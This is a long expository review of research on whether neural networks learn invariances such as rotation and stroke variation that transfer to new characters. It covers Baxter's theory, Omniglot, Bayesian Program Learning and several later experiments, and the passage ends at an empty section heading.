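Characters escape the theorem more completely because they are flat. If a point of a letter moves within the page, its line of motion also lies in the page, so the move is hidden only when the page is seen edge-on and cannot be read. From any other direction, a distant viewer sees every area on the page shrink by the same factor. The ratio of two areas, such as those of two triangles marked on the page, is therefore the same in every readable view, and it can distinguish many patterns. Moses and Ullman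 accordingly treat flat objects as a restricted class that does not conflict with their result.

Some characters can still be confused, since a circle seen at an angle is an ellipse and a round "O" on a slanted page can look like a zero. Handwriting also varies in ways that a change of viewpoint does not cover. If the two uprights of an "H" move together at the top in tiny steps, the letter becomes an "A", although no single step changes what a reader would call it. By the same reasoning as for "6" and "9", *f* can be insensitive to small changes of shape but not exactly invariant to them.

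### Networks that ignore too much

These proofs concern invariances that a designer might demand. Trained networks can also acquire invariances that nobody asked for.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that can run backwards, so that every output corresponds to exactly one image. Some of its output numbers are the category scores, and the rest have no effect on the answer. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 categories. This worked for handwritten digits as well as photographs. The network's error rate on a standard photograph test was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a widely used network. They also produced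 the same kind of failure in a conventional network by adjusting one image until its scores matched those of another.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the labels of its training images. If a few features are enough for that, the network gains nothing by using the others, even if a person would consider them essential. Baxter's toy network did the same after training on a single task. Jacobsen and colleagues propose training a second classifier to read the category from the numbers that the first one ignores, while training the network to make this impossible. They prove that all the information about the category then ends up in the scores, provided the training succeeds fully and the test images change only in certain ways.

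Training for invariance can make a network worse. Engineers often train networks to keep their answer when an attacker changes each pixel slightly, which wrongly assumes that small changes in pixels never change the category. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed this even for handwritten digits, where changing 20 pixels could turn a "3" into a "5". Its automatic method for finding such changes looks for the closest image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, then copies parts of the difference into the original.

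Researchers tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could alter its answer. When they changed images by hand within that limit, the network agreed with human judges on only 12% of them. When an automatic method made the changes, it agreed on 60%. The guarantee still held, but the network kept its answer even when the changes had turned the image into a different digit. Networks trained to resist much smaller changes, below 0.1 per pixel, were also more vulnerable to this attack than ordinary networks.

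Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance between images that always puts images of the same category closer together than images of different categories is as hard as solving the recognition problem itself. Baxter concedes much the same about the canonical distortion measure.

Later work is more encouraging. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that a network can become fairly robust to both kinds of attack if it trains on examples of both at once, but not if it trains on one kind after the other. People still had to judge which changes mattered by labelling the altered images, because the researchers found that an algorithm from earlier work did not label them correctly.

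Excessive invariance also occurs outside digit recognition and without an attacker. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments in which Feather and colleagues generated artificial images and sounds that produced the same activity in a given layer of a network as a real example did. They tested more than a dozen vision networks and two speech networks that recognise 793 words. People could often recognise the inputs that matched an early layer, but for deep layers their accuracy fell to near chance, and the images looked like noise. Training the networks against small perturbations helped most but did not close the gap between human and network recognition. The networks were therefore invariant to changes that make a word unrecognisable to people, and a new word might depend on one of the distinctions they discarded. Such inputs would rarely occur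 naturally, so the result does not show that the networks confuse ordinary words.

The proofs leave room only for a weaker version of Baxter's claim, in which invariance is approximate and covers a limited range of transformations within a class of similar objects. For characters, the output of *f* could change only slightly when any character tilts by up to 20 or 30 degrees, and by less than the distance to the output for the nearest different character. The mathematics allows such an *f* to work for characters outside its training set, but doesn't guarantee that a learner will find it.

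## Learning from some characters and testing on others

To test Baxter's claim about characters, a researcher can train a learner on some characters and measure how easily it learns others. If it learns them easily, there are two possible explanations. The learner may have discovered which changes leave a character the same, as Baxter proposed. Or it may have learned the parts that characters have in common, such as loops, hooks and crossbars, so that a new character is a new arrangement of familiar parts. Some of the experiments separate these explanations much better than others.

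### Baxter's first networks

Baxter tried the idea on artificial tasks. In the simplest experiment, the input was a string of five +1s and −1s, and each candidate for *f* was a network with 15 weights of +1 or −1 that turned the string into three such values. Baxter picked one of these 32,768 networks as the true representation, made up tasks that depended only on its output, and searched by computer for every candidate that fitted the training tasks perfectly. With many tasks and examples, the representations found this way made new tasks easier to learn and were nearly as useful as the true one. With few, the representations were worse than none, because the learner was restricted to a bad *f*.

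Two further experiments used neural networks. One was on the earlier problem of reordered 0s and 1s. In the other, each of the 40 possible inputs was a ring of ten pixels with one to four neighbouring pixels lit, and the 14 tasks depended on how many pixels were lit but not on where. A network that learned a single task needed roughly 100 to 150 random examples to get all 40 inputs right. When it learned at least 17 tasks together, fewer than 21 examples of each were enough. Since 21 random draws cover 16 or 17 of the 40 inputs on average, the network must have worked out the rest from what the tasks had in common.

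However, a new task on the ring only required sorting the same four patterns in a new way, whereas a new letter is a pattern the learner has never seen. These experiments therefore show that the method works but provide little evidence about characters.

Baxter also proposed a test on real characters. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues had built a network that read handwritten digits in postal codes. Its last hidden layer had 30 units, connected to ten output units, one for each digit. In Baxter's terms, the 30 units are the output of *f* and the ten output units are ten *g*s. Baxter suggested keeping *f* and using it to learn "A", "B" and so on. He guessed that this would work for few new characters, because ten digits provide too little information about characters in general. If it worked for many, that would be evidence against the thesis. Baxter did not run this test, but Lake and colleagues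 later ran a similar one with far more characters.

### Four hundred printed kanji

In 1997, Baxter and Bartlett tested the method on 90,918 scanned images of printed kanji, some clean and some badly degraded, covering 3,018 characters.

Baxter and Bartlett trained a network to recognise 400 of the characters, using 90% of the images for training and the rest for testing. The network had one output per character, and every output was a weighted sum of the same features, *f*. They used the 400 sets of weights to work out how much each feature should count, which gave an estimate of the canonical distortion measure. They then gave each test image the label of the closest training image according to this measure.

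This system misclassified 7.5% of the test images when it had to distinguish all 3,018 characters. A research group in Buffalo had achieved an error rate of 4.8% on the same data with carefully selected features and a hand-tailored matching routine. Baxter and Bartlett called their result "surprisingly low", since the network had learned its features from raw images and they had not tuned the distance.

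The training data included images of the other 2,618 characters, but training treated them all as a single character. Including them probably helped, because the features could adapt to the general look of these images. But a network that mapped all 2,618 to one point would have done just as well in training, and then failed the test almost completely. The real network still kept them apart. If the test images were spread evenly over the characters, its error on the 2,618 was at most about 8.6%, and it was that high only if the network made no mistakes on the other 400.

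The experiment also did not test learning from a few examples, since the system stored about 27 images of each character, and printed copies of a character differ much less than handwritten ones. The 7.5% is compared only with the hand-tailored system. Simply comparing pixels might also have done fairly well on printed characters, so it's hard to say how much the learned features contributed.

Either shared transformations or shared parts could explain the result. Scanned characters share variations such as blur, damage and changes of font, but kanji also share many components, and 400 kanji probably contain most of the common ones. Baxter and Bartlett found each character's nearest neighbours under the learned distance, and many looked very similar to it. The exact canonical distortion measure would put all pairs of different characters equally far apart, so the learned distance reflected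 similarities in shape that the exact measure does not. That is probably why it worked on characters it was not trained to separate, and it seems to fit shared parts better than shared transformations.

### Transformations learned from letters

Miller and colleagues transferred transformations and nothing else. They lined up many handwritten copies of one character, recorded how much each copy had to move, and used those records to recognise other characters. They call the lining-up process congealing. For a set of black-and-white images of the letter "A", it works as follows:

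1. At each pixel position, the program measures how much the images disagree, using entropy. A pixel that is white in half of the images and black in the other half scores 1 bit, and a pixel that is the same colour in all of them scores 0. The total over all positions shows how badly the images are misaligned.
2. The program rotates the first image slightly. If the total falls, it keeps the change. If not, it tries a rotation in the opposite direction, and if that does not help either, it leaves the image alone.
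3. It does the same with small shifts, stretches and slants, and then moves on to the next image.
4. After each pass through the images, it rescales all of them by the same factor to keep their average size constant. Without this step, it could lower the total by shrinking every character until it disappeared.
5. It repeats the process until the images stop changing.

At the end, the program has a sharper set of "A"s and, for each one, the affine transformation (a combination of shifts, rotations, stretches and slants) that lined it up. The reverse of that transformation describes how a particular writer's "A" differs from the standard one.

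The alignment can get stuck. Miller and colleagues made 100 rotated copies of a single "4" and congealed them. When the rotations spanned less than 68 degrees, all the copies ended up in the same position. With a wider range, they formed two groups, because the horizontal part of some "4"s had lined up with the vertical part of others.

To recognise a digit, the program aligns it with the stored images of each digit in turn and checks how well it fits. This step caused the error on the "8" in the experiment with 1,000 examples per digit. *Data Driven Image Models through Continuous Joint Alignment* (2006), by Learned-Miller (the Miller of the earlier paper), shows the ten results of aligning one "8" with each digit. The version aligned with the "1"s is a plausible "1", so the program cannot reject it by fit alone.

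The solution is to score each digit by

P(*T*) × P(aligned image | digit),

where *T* is the transformation that the alignment needed. The squeezed "8" does well on the second factor. It does very badly on the first, because almost no real character needs to become ten times narrower to match the others. The program estimates P(*T*) from the transformations that congealing recorded, so *T* is likely if many training images needed something close to it.

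P(*T*) doesn't include which character the transformations came from, so the program can learn it from one character and use it for another. Miller and colleagues congealed 100 "A"s and then gave the program one example of each digit. The program applied the transformations of the "A"s to each example and treated the resulting artificial handwritten digits as real training data.

A simple template match with one example per digit was right 29.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Using the artificial digits and alignment raised accuracy to 60.0%, and including P(*T*) raised it to 89.3%. Accuracy therefore depended on knowing which transformations were likely as well as which were possible.

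The 89.3% is flattering in one respect, because Miller and colleagues picked a typical example of each digit by hand, which they compare to a teacher showing a student a model letter. *Learning from one example in machine vision by sharing probability densities* (Miller, 2002) reports 88.6% for a digit classifier that also used hand-picked examples. With randomly chosen examples, Learned-Miller reports an average of 74.7%, against 32.6% for the template match. The 2006 paper reports 48.2% for the template match on hand-picked examples, so the gain there is about 41 points, not 60. That is still a big gain from a hundred or so examples of unrelated characters.

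Learned-Miller also tested Baxter's premise more directly, by checking whether different letters vary in the same way. Congealing ten sets of 100 letters gave ten probability distributions over transformations. Each was closer to those of the other letters than to a simple bell-shaped distribution centred on no change. Learned-Miller says this suggests the distributions are similar but is "not a rigorous proof". The bell curve is a weak baseline, and it would have been useful to see how well the digit classifier did with it. If a crude preference for small changes worked almost as well as P(*T*), the program would have learned very little from the letters.

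Of all these experiments, this one gives the clearest support for shared transformations, because the program could not have learned anything else from the "A"s, such as that characters have loops or crossbars. But the researchers chose the family of transformations in advance, and the letters supplied only the probabilities. Writers also differ in ways that an affine transformation can't reproduce, such as adding a crossbar to a "7" or a loop to a "2". That may account for part of the remaining error, especially when the single example is unusual.

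### Omniglot

Ten digits are a small test, and most researchers who study learning from one example have since used Omniglot. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum describe the dataset in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). They took 1,623 printed characters, including some from alphabets invented for television shows and video games, and paid people online to copy them with a mouse or trackpad. Twenty people drew each character, and the website recorded the path of the cursor as well as the final image. Learners train on the background set, which has 964 characters from 30 of the alphabets, and are tested on characters from the other 20. The test characters are therefore properly held out, unlike the 2,618 kanji.

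The one-shot test uses ten of those alphabets, with 40 trials for each. In every trial, one person drew the image to identify and another drew the 20 candidates. The candidates all come from one alphabet, which makes the test harder. In a separate experiment, where an image appeared for 50 milliseconds, people mostly confused characters with others from the same alphabet.

The human error rate of 4.5% comes from 40 people who each did one trial per alphabet, for a total of 400 answers, of which about 18 were wrong. Lake and colleagues' program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), had an error rate of 3.3%, or about 13 mistakes in 400. A gap of about five answers is too small to show that the program is better than people.

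The same researchers also trained an ordinary image-recognition network to name the 964 background characters, using 18 examples of each. They then discarded its final layer and compared new characters by the activity of the layer below. This is close to the test that Baxter proposed for the postal-code network, except that the training covered hundreds of characters instead of ten. The error rate was 13.5%, compared with 38.8% for template matching on centred images, which involved no learning. So the network's *f* was useful for characters from alphabets it had never seen, though it still made three times as many mistakes as people.

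When the researchers trained the network on only five alphabets, its error rose to 24.0% with one choice of alphabets and 22.3% with another. This agrees with Baxter's prediction that *f* improves with the number of tasks. However, fewer characters also meant fewer images, so the higher error could have come from the smaller amount of data and not the smaller variety of characters.

### The objection from strokes

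In *One shot learning of simple visual concepts* (2011), Lake, Salakhutdinov and colleagues responded to the work of Miller and colleagues. They agreed that knowledge of changes in size, position and rotation is important, but argued that people know much more. People know that characters are made of pen strokes, and they agree remarkably well on what the strokes are. All 20 people who copied one Cyrillic character drew it in a single stroke, starting at the top right. For a character from Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, 19 of the 20 began with the top stroke.

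Their first program grouped about 40,000 recorded strokes into a library of 1,000. Given one image of a new character, it searched the library for a few strokes that would reproduce the image. It then checked how well the same strokes, with small changes in their positions, fit another image. It chose the right character out of 20 56.3% of the time. A neural network without built-in knowledge of strokes was right 39.6% of the time, and comparing pixels was right 17.5% of the time.

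People scored 97.6% when Lake and colleagues asked them whether two drawings showed the same character. That task was easier, since someone who always answered "different" would have scored 75%. The experiment also did not include congealing, so it shows that a program that uses strokes can beat a network that doesn't, but not that knowledge of strokes helps more than knowledge of transformations.

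BPL gives better evidence because it was also tested with parts removed, to see which ones mattered. Its procedure for drawing a character joins short pen movements from a library of 1,250 into strokes and specifies how each stroke attaches to the earlier ones. Each copy of the character varies a little in the shape, size and attachment of its strokes, and in its overall size and position. Given one example, BPL finds the procedures most likely to have produced it, adjusts them to fit each of the 20 candidates, and chooses the best match.

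The researchers tested three weakened versions:

| Version of BPL | Errors on the one-shot test |
|---|---|
| Complete | 3.3% |
| No learned preference for common strokes and arrangements | 3.5% |
| Copies allowed to vary three times as much as real ones | 11.0% |
| Every character drawn as one long stroke | 14.0% |

In the second row, removing what BPL had learned about which strokes and arrangements are common made almost no difference. This counts against the idea that characters are easy to learn because their parts are familiar. The paper's supplement concludes that a more general notion of parts may be enough for classification, though familiar parts matter for some of the creative tasks.

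The third row supports Baxter. BPL learned from the background characters how much two copies of a character usually differ, and applied the same limits to every new character. When the researchers loosened those limits, errors more than tripled. This resembles what happened to the "8". A program that allows too much variation can mistake a wrong character for the right one. The researchers loosened all the limits at once, so the result doesn't show whether those on the strokes or those on the whole character mattered more.

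The last row shows why strokes matter despite the second row. Most of the variation that BPL permits applies to individual strokes, so BPL has to divide a character into strokes first. If one arm of a "K" is longer in one copy than in another, a change to a single stroke accounts for the difference, but no affine transformation of the whole letter does. I think of such changes as shared transformations too, because they follow the same rules in every character. They differ from those in Baxter's example, and a machine that straightened whole letters would not remove them.

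BPL can rescale and shift a whole character but not rotate it, yet it does about as well as people on Omniglot, so tilt is probably a minor part of the test. This makes sense because the people who drew the characters were copying upright printed ones on a screen, and BPL can absorb a slight tilt by bending the strokes. Although Omniglot is a good test of learning new characters, it is a weak test of small rotations, which were Baxter's example.

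A program can match people's scores without working the way people do. Lake and colleagues argue that people learn new characters partly by working out the pen movements behind them, citing earlier behavioural studies and their own results. The 2011 experiment offers some support. The stroke program's similarity scores had a correlation of 0.72 with people's judgements of which characters look alike, compared with 0.63 for the neural network and 0.14 for pixels. The lead over the network is modest and comes from only 24 characters.

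People can also draw a new character after seeing it once, which an *f* that discards tilt and style could not do alone. When judges tried to tell BPL's drawings from people's, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the looser limits on variation they were right 80% of the time, and with one long stroke per character, 65%. Baxter's claim concerns only recognizing a character, so the ability to draw one doesn't count against it, but it suggests that people keep more information about a character than recognition requires.

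### Easier versions of the test

Many later Omniglot results look better than BPL's, but most come from easier versions of the test. In their 2019 review, Lake and colleagues describe two common changes. One is to choose the 20 candidates from different alphabets. The other is to rotate every training character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and count each rotated copy as a new character, which quadruples the number of training characters. The table gives error rates from the review.

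| Method | Original test, 30 training alphabets | Original test, 5 training alphabets | Same-alphabet test, rotated characters added | Mixed-alphabet test, rotated characters added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – | – |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | – | – | – |
| Ordinary image network | 13.5% | 23.2% | – | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
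| Variational homoencoder | 18.7% | – | – | 4.8% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The prototypical network's row is the most useful because it has a result in every column. The network learns an *f* that puts images of the same character close together by training on thousands of small one-shot problems made from the training characters. It then gives a new image the label of the nearest example. Its error falls from 30.1% with about 146 training characters to 13.7% with 964 and 6.0% with 3,856. The training procedure differed slightly between these runs, but the trend matches the prediction of Baxter's theory that training on more tasks produces an *f* that works better on new ones.

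The rotated copies help because they give the network more categories to practise on. They don't teach it invariance to rotation, because a letter on its side counts as a different letter, so the network learns that a quarter turn changes the category.

The attentive recurrent comparator has the lowest error in the table, 1.5%, which is below the human error rate on a same-alphabet test. It compares two images by looking back and forth between them, so it does not fit Baxter's picture, in which *f* recodes each image separately. The researchers also trained it on images they had randomly shifted, rescaled and slanted, so they supplied the shared transformations themselves. According to the review, the method needs both these distorted images and the rotated characters.

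BPL performs almost as well when trained on five alphabets as on 30, whereas the networks get much worse. Lake and colleagues consider five alphabets a fairer comparison with people, most of whom can read only one or a few. The difference probably arises because BPL is designed to represent characters as strokes, while the networks have to learn something equivalent from images.

Some later methods are not trained on other characters. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) presents one that uses only the single example, and reports "good (albeit not excellent)" classification on the unaltered test. This complicates the use of Omniglot as evidence for transfer, because a method can achieve some success using assumptions that its designers built in. A high score is evidence for a learned *f* only if it exceeds the same method's score without the background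 alphabets.

Current text-reading systems still perform very differently across scripts. On *GlotOCR Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 scores 83.2% on text in the Latin script and 20.0% on Telugu, a script from southern India, while a Gemini model scores 95.3% and 92.0%. Even with a perfect *f*, a system would need examples to learn which letter each Telugu shape stands for. A low score could therefore mean that the system's representation does not carry over to Telugu, or only that it has had too few examples of Telugu text.

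## Whether networks carry an invariance from one class to another

When a network does badly on a new character, the cause could be the network or the data, because real characters may not all vary in the same way. Researchers can rule out the data as the cause by applying the same variation to every class. If a network then handles that variation for some classes but not others, it has failed to learn an invariance that all the classes share.

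### Classes with only five examples

For their test, Zhou and colleagues used Kuzushiji-49, a dataset with 49 classes of characters from classical Japanese texts. They made three versions of it. In the first, they rotated each image by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. In the second, they replaced the black background with a random shade of grey, and in the third, they thickened or thinned the strokes. They changed each image only once, before training, so in the rotated version a class with five images had only five angles.

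The second largest class had a quarter as many images as the largest, the third had a ninth, and so on down to a minimum of five. The largest class supplied about 61% of the 7,864 training images. By this rule, only six classes had more than 100 images and about 20 had just five. The researchers made 30 training sets with the classes in different orders, so the results did not depend on which characters were common.

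They measured invariance by comparing the classifier's probabilities for an image *x* with its probabilities for a changed copy *x′*:

*D* = the sum over all classes *j* of P(*j* | *x*) × log [P(*j* | *x*) / P(*j* | *x′*)].

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose a classifier gives an image a 90% chance of being one character and a 10% chance of being another, and after a rotation it gives each 50%. Then *D* is about 0.37. Zhou and colleagues averaged *D* over many images and changes. A classifier that gives every image the same probabilities also scores zero, so the measure has to be read together with accuracy.

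The divergence also rose as classes got smaller when the background or stroke width varied instead of rotation, and a second type of network showed the same pattern. The researchers also tried resampling, which trains the network on images from small classes more often. This lowered the divergence but left a large gap between small and large classes, probably because resampling repeats the same five angles without adding new ones.

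Small classes had fewer original images as well as fewer angles, so Zhou and colleagues ran a control in which every class started with five original images and the larger classes just had more randomly transformed copies of those five. The pattern was the same, so the cause was mostly the number of transformations the network had seen in each class.

This is a poor result for automatic transfer, but it does not contradict Baxter's theory, which guarantees a good *f* only after training on many tasks. Here the network had only about half a dozen classes with many examples. The measure also applies to the final answer, *g*(*f*(*x*)), and five examples are very few for learning *g*. If *f* had been exactly invariant, the answers would have been too, whatever *g* was, so *f* was not exactly invariant. But a badly trained *g* can turn a small change in *f* into a large change in the answer.

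### A generator that never receives the labels

Zhou and colleagues then tried to transfer the transformations explicitly. They trained a second network, a generator, that takes an image and some random numbers and produces a variation of the image. They adapted it from a system that translates pictures from one style into another. The generator is trained on images of all classes without their class labels. Each image already shows which character it is, so the generator can learn mainly the kinds of change that occur throughout the data.

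While training the classifier, the researchers replaced about half of the images in each batch with generated variations and kept the original labels, so a character with five images could appear in many shades or stroke widths. The table shows the average of the per-class accuracies. All the results use resampling and a training objective designed for unbalanced data.

| Images | Without the generator | With the generator | With the true transformation |
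|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, varied background | 54.1% | 58.9% | 54.5% |
| Characters, varied stroke width | 50.4% | 56.8% | 60.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.3% | 81.4% | – |
| Small photographs, 10 categories | 76.7% | 78.8% | – |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 43.2% | 44.4% | – |

For the last column, the researchers applied new random changes of the same kind they had used to build the data. The generator did better than the true transformation on backgrounds, and the researchers suggest that it had also learned some natural variation in the handwriting.

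The stroke-width results are the most informative for Baxter's claim. The generator could learn stroke variation mainly from the common characters, and the variations it produced helped the classifier with the rare ones. The training images therefore contained information about a shared transformation that ordinary training had not fully used.

There is no such result for rotation, Baxter's own example. Zhou and colleagues did not try it because they knew of no work in which this kind of generator had learned to rotate images. The generator also reduced invariance for the largest classes, which already had plenty of real examples and where its imperfect images did more harm than good. It gave no improvement on a collection of photographs of 8,142 species.

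### One missing pose

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, used classes of similar size and withheld a single pose of one class. They made eight copies of every image in a set of handwritten digits, turned by 0, 45, 90 degrees and so on. They then removed all the upright copies of one digit, say "5", from the training set, so the network saw "5" in seven poses and the other nine digits in all eight. They tested whether the network could recognise upright "5"s, and repeated this with each digit in turn.

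They tried a fully connected network, a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across the image, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to each other. All three did nearly as well on new images in familiar poses as on their training images, but considerably worse on the missing pose.

Networks sometimes learn a general rule long after memorising their training examples, an effect called grokking. That did not happen here, even after more than 1,000 passes through the data. The networks did recognise the missing pose once they were trained on enough angles. The nearest pose they have seen is 45 degrees from the missing one with eight angles, but only 10 degrees away with 36.

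The test is harsh because no upright image in the training set is a "5", so a network can use orientation to rule out "5" for upright images without ever being wrong during training. When the missing pose is the upright "6", there is also a conflict, because the training set contains upside-down "9"s that look like it but are labelled "9". This conflict affects only "6" and "9".

### Why the neighbouring poses matter

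Perin and Deny explain the failure with a theory of very wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, training a network is equivalent to kernel regression, the similarity-based method that Tahmasebi and Jegelka analysed. The architecture fixes the similarity function before training.

Take one image of each of two digits, A and B, and make *N* rotated copies of each. Label the copies of A +1 and the copies of B −1, and arrange them in a ring so that the two digits alternate. Assume that the similarity between two images depends only on how many places apart they are on the ring. Now remove one image and predict its label from the rest. The error is

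ε = (1/λ*ₙ*) / (the average of 1/λ over all frequencies).

The pattern of similarities around the ring can be split into waves of different frequencies, and each λ is the strength of one wave. λ*ₙ* is the strength of the fastest wave, which changes sign at every place, exactly as the labels +1, −1, +1, −1 do. The prediction has the right sign if ε is below 1.

The formula follows from a standard result. If *K* is the table of similarities and *y* the list of labels, the error on a left-out image is its entry in *K*⁻¹*y* divided by its diagonal entry in *K*⁻¹. Since *y* is the fastest wave, *K*⁻¹ multiplies it by 1/λ*ₙ*, and every diagonal entry of *K*⁻¹ is the average of 1/λ.

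The smallest case has four images, with two digits each shown upright and upside down. Let *a* be the similarity between images of different digits and *b* the similarity between the two poses of the same digit, where identical images have similarity 1. The four λs are then 1 + 2*a* + *b*, 1 − *b* (twice) and 1 − 2*a* + *b*, and the last is λ*ₙ*. The table uses made-up similarities.

| Different digits (*a*) | Same digit, other pose (*b*) | Error ε | Answer for the missing image |
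|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.01 | Wrong |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.98 | Barely right |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.43 | Right |

In the first row, the missing image resembles the other digit more than it resembles its own other pose, and the method gets it wrong. Moving the digits further apart (second row) or the poses closer together (third row) brings the error below 1.

Perin and Deny found the same two influences with real digits. For fully connected networks, λ*ₙ* rose roughly in line with the squared distance between the average images of the two digits. The average of 1/λ rose with the density of each digit's orbit, meaning how closely its rotated copies crowd together. Networks therefore recognize the missing pose when the classes are far apart and the poses are close together. In this theory, seeing other digits, such as the "4", in every pose does not help a network recognize a missing pose of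 the "5".

The theory assumes that digits alternate evenly around a ring. Real digits do not, so Perin and Deny averaged the table of similarities as an approximation. The formula still tracked the exact kernel error closely for most architectures. With 13 images of each digit, an ordinary trained network improved as the number of angles increased, much as the theory predicted, with no sudden jump that would suggest it had learned rotation.

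Networks do generalise when the invariance is built in. Some convolutional networks average each detector's response over all positions at the end, which makes them invariant to shifts, and these recognised digits in missing positions perfectly. A convolutional network without this averaging did not generalise well. The averaging network also made fairly small errors on missing *rotations*, although it was not designed for them and the formula fitted it less well. Perin and Deny suspect that it uses local details that survive rotation.

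The main limit of the theory is that the similarity function never changes during training. In Baxter's terms, *f* is fixed before training, whereas Baxter proposes to learn it. The theory explains why a network with a fixed *f* cannot transfer a symmetry, but Perin and Deny accept that networks that learn new features might sometimes do so. Their experiments with ordinary networks are better evidence on that point, though those networks learned from only ten digits, which Baxter expected to be too few.

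### Invariance that does carry over

Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, got a much better result from a test closer to Baxter's picture. They cut 61 objects out of photographs, applied transformations such as rotation, blur or a change of colour, and pasted them onto nature scenes. Each object was its own class, so images within a class differed only in transformation and background.

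They measured the representation *f* directly rather than the final answer. Their measure, sensitivity, is the distance between the representations of two images that differ only in the transformation, divided by the average distance between the representations of any two images. A score of 0 means complete invariance, and a score of 1 means that transforming an object changes its representation as much as swapping the image for another. They trained a separate network for each of 18 transformations and tested each network on several kinds of image. The table gives the averages.

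| Test images | Trained on the same transformation | Trained on a different one | Trained on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects seen in training | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Random pixel patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Everyday photographs, 10 categories | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The networks were almost as invariant for new objects as for those they had trained on, but much less invariant for random patterns. This suggests that they learned something about how objects in photographs change rather than a general rule for rotating or blurring any grid of pixels. By contrast, *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* reports that small networks trained on randomly rotated digits stayed fairly invariant on images of pure noise.

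Speicher and colleagues also tested whether the invariance helped with new tasks. They trained a network on 30 objects with three transformations, froze all but the last layer, and trained a new last layer to recognise 30 other objects. This is Baxter's arrangement, with a fixed *f* and a simple new *g*. Networks trained on the transformations used in the new task did clearly better than networks trained on different ones. Matching the transformations made more difference than changing the architecture or increasing the training set from 1,000 to 500,000 images. On everyday photographs the effect was smaller but still substantial, and the number of training images mattered at least as much.

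Several differences between the experiments could explain why this one succeeded. Every class appeared equally often and under the full range of transformations, so orientation gave no information about the class. With 50,000 training images and 30 classes, each object appeared about 1,700 times. Zhou and colleagues asked whether a network would extend an invariance to a class it had barely seen, and Perin and Deny asked the same about a pose missing for one class. Speicher and colleagues asked whether an *f* trained on many well-covered classes would suit new ones, which is the question Baxter's claim raises.

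A network that learns one invariance does not thereby learn others. In the table above, training on a different transformation gave almost no advantage over training on none. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, found the same with point clouds, the sets of points in space that a laser scanner produces. They trained ten types of network to keep their representations stable when objects turned, points shifted at random and parts of an object were hidden. The networks improved on types of damage similar to those in training, by 13.4 percentage points on one that imitates a laser scanner, but not on unrelated types.

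The same work shows that built-in invariance to one change can come with low robustness to another. Networks designed to be invariant to rotation gave nearly the same output when an object was turned, but were among the least robust to random noise on four of the five collections of objects. After the extra training, the best ordinary network matched the best rotation-invariant one, with 82.3% accuracy on damaged data. These experiments used the same classes for training and testing, so they don't show whether the invariances would extend to new classes.

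### Learning the transformation itself

Another approach is to give the network a separate component for the transformation, so that it does not have to learn rotation as a by-product of classifying digits. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* does this with a latent operator. The network turns an image into a list of 70 numbers, and the operator is a matrix that changes this list as rotating the image by one step would. Applying the matrix three times represents three steps of rotation.

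In training, the network receives two rotated copies of a digit and how many steps each was rotated. It applies the inverse of the operator that many times to each copy, and learns to make the two results agree. A classifier then identifies the digit from the result. At test time the network isn't given the angle, so it tries every number of steps and picks the one that brings the image closest to stored examples in the standard pose.

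The researchers trained the network on digits rotated by up to 72 degrees in either direction, in steps of 36 degrees, and tested it on rotations around the full circle. A similar network without an operator had an accuracy of 74% to 79% within the training range and 25% to 32% outside it. The network with a learned operator stayed between 85% and 89% at every angle. For vertical shifts, accuracy fell as low as 14% without the operator but stayed above 91% with it. Horizontal shifts were harder, and accuracy with the operator fell from 94% to 72% at the largest shift.

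The operator can extrapolate because repeating a familiar step leads to unfamiliar angles. For example, five steps of 36 degrees make a half-turn, even if the network has never seen one. The same operator is used for every digit, which could work only if the digits share the transformation. But all the digits had the same limited range of poses in training, so the experiment shows transfer to new angles, not from one class to another. A direct test would give some digits the full range and others only part of it. Training also required knowing how far each copy had turned, which a learner looking at ordinary photographs would not know. The researchers note that nobody has yet shown this kind of method working for unfamiliar poses on large, complex image collections.

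*Unsupervised Learning of Invariance Transformations* (Vučković, Stock and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that looks for the transformations in unlabelled images. If letters appear equally often at every position in a picture, how often two pixels are dark together depends only on where they lie relative to each other. Shifting all the pixels by the same amount therefore doesn't change a table of these frequencies for every pair of pixels. The method searches for rearrangements of the pixels that leave the table nearly unchanged. These are the candidate invariances. The method does not need two views of the same object.

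Vučković and colleagues recognise, however, that pairs of pixels can mislead the program. When letters appear at random positions on a picture whose edges wrap around, a half-turn also leaves the table unchanged, even if no letter ever appears upside down. This is because a half-turn swaps the two ends of the line joining a pair of pixels, and the table does not depend on which end comes first. The program could therefore propose an invariance that confuses "6" with "9". The search is also slow, because the number of possible rearrangements grows extremely fast with the number of pixels. The researchers present their work as showing that the information is there, and do not claim that a brain or a practical program could use it this way.

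### Solid objects in unusual poses

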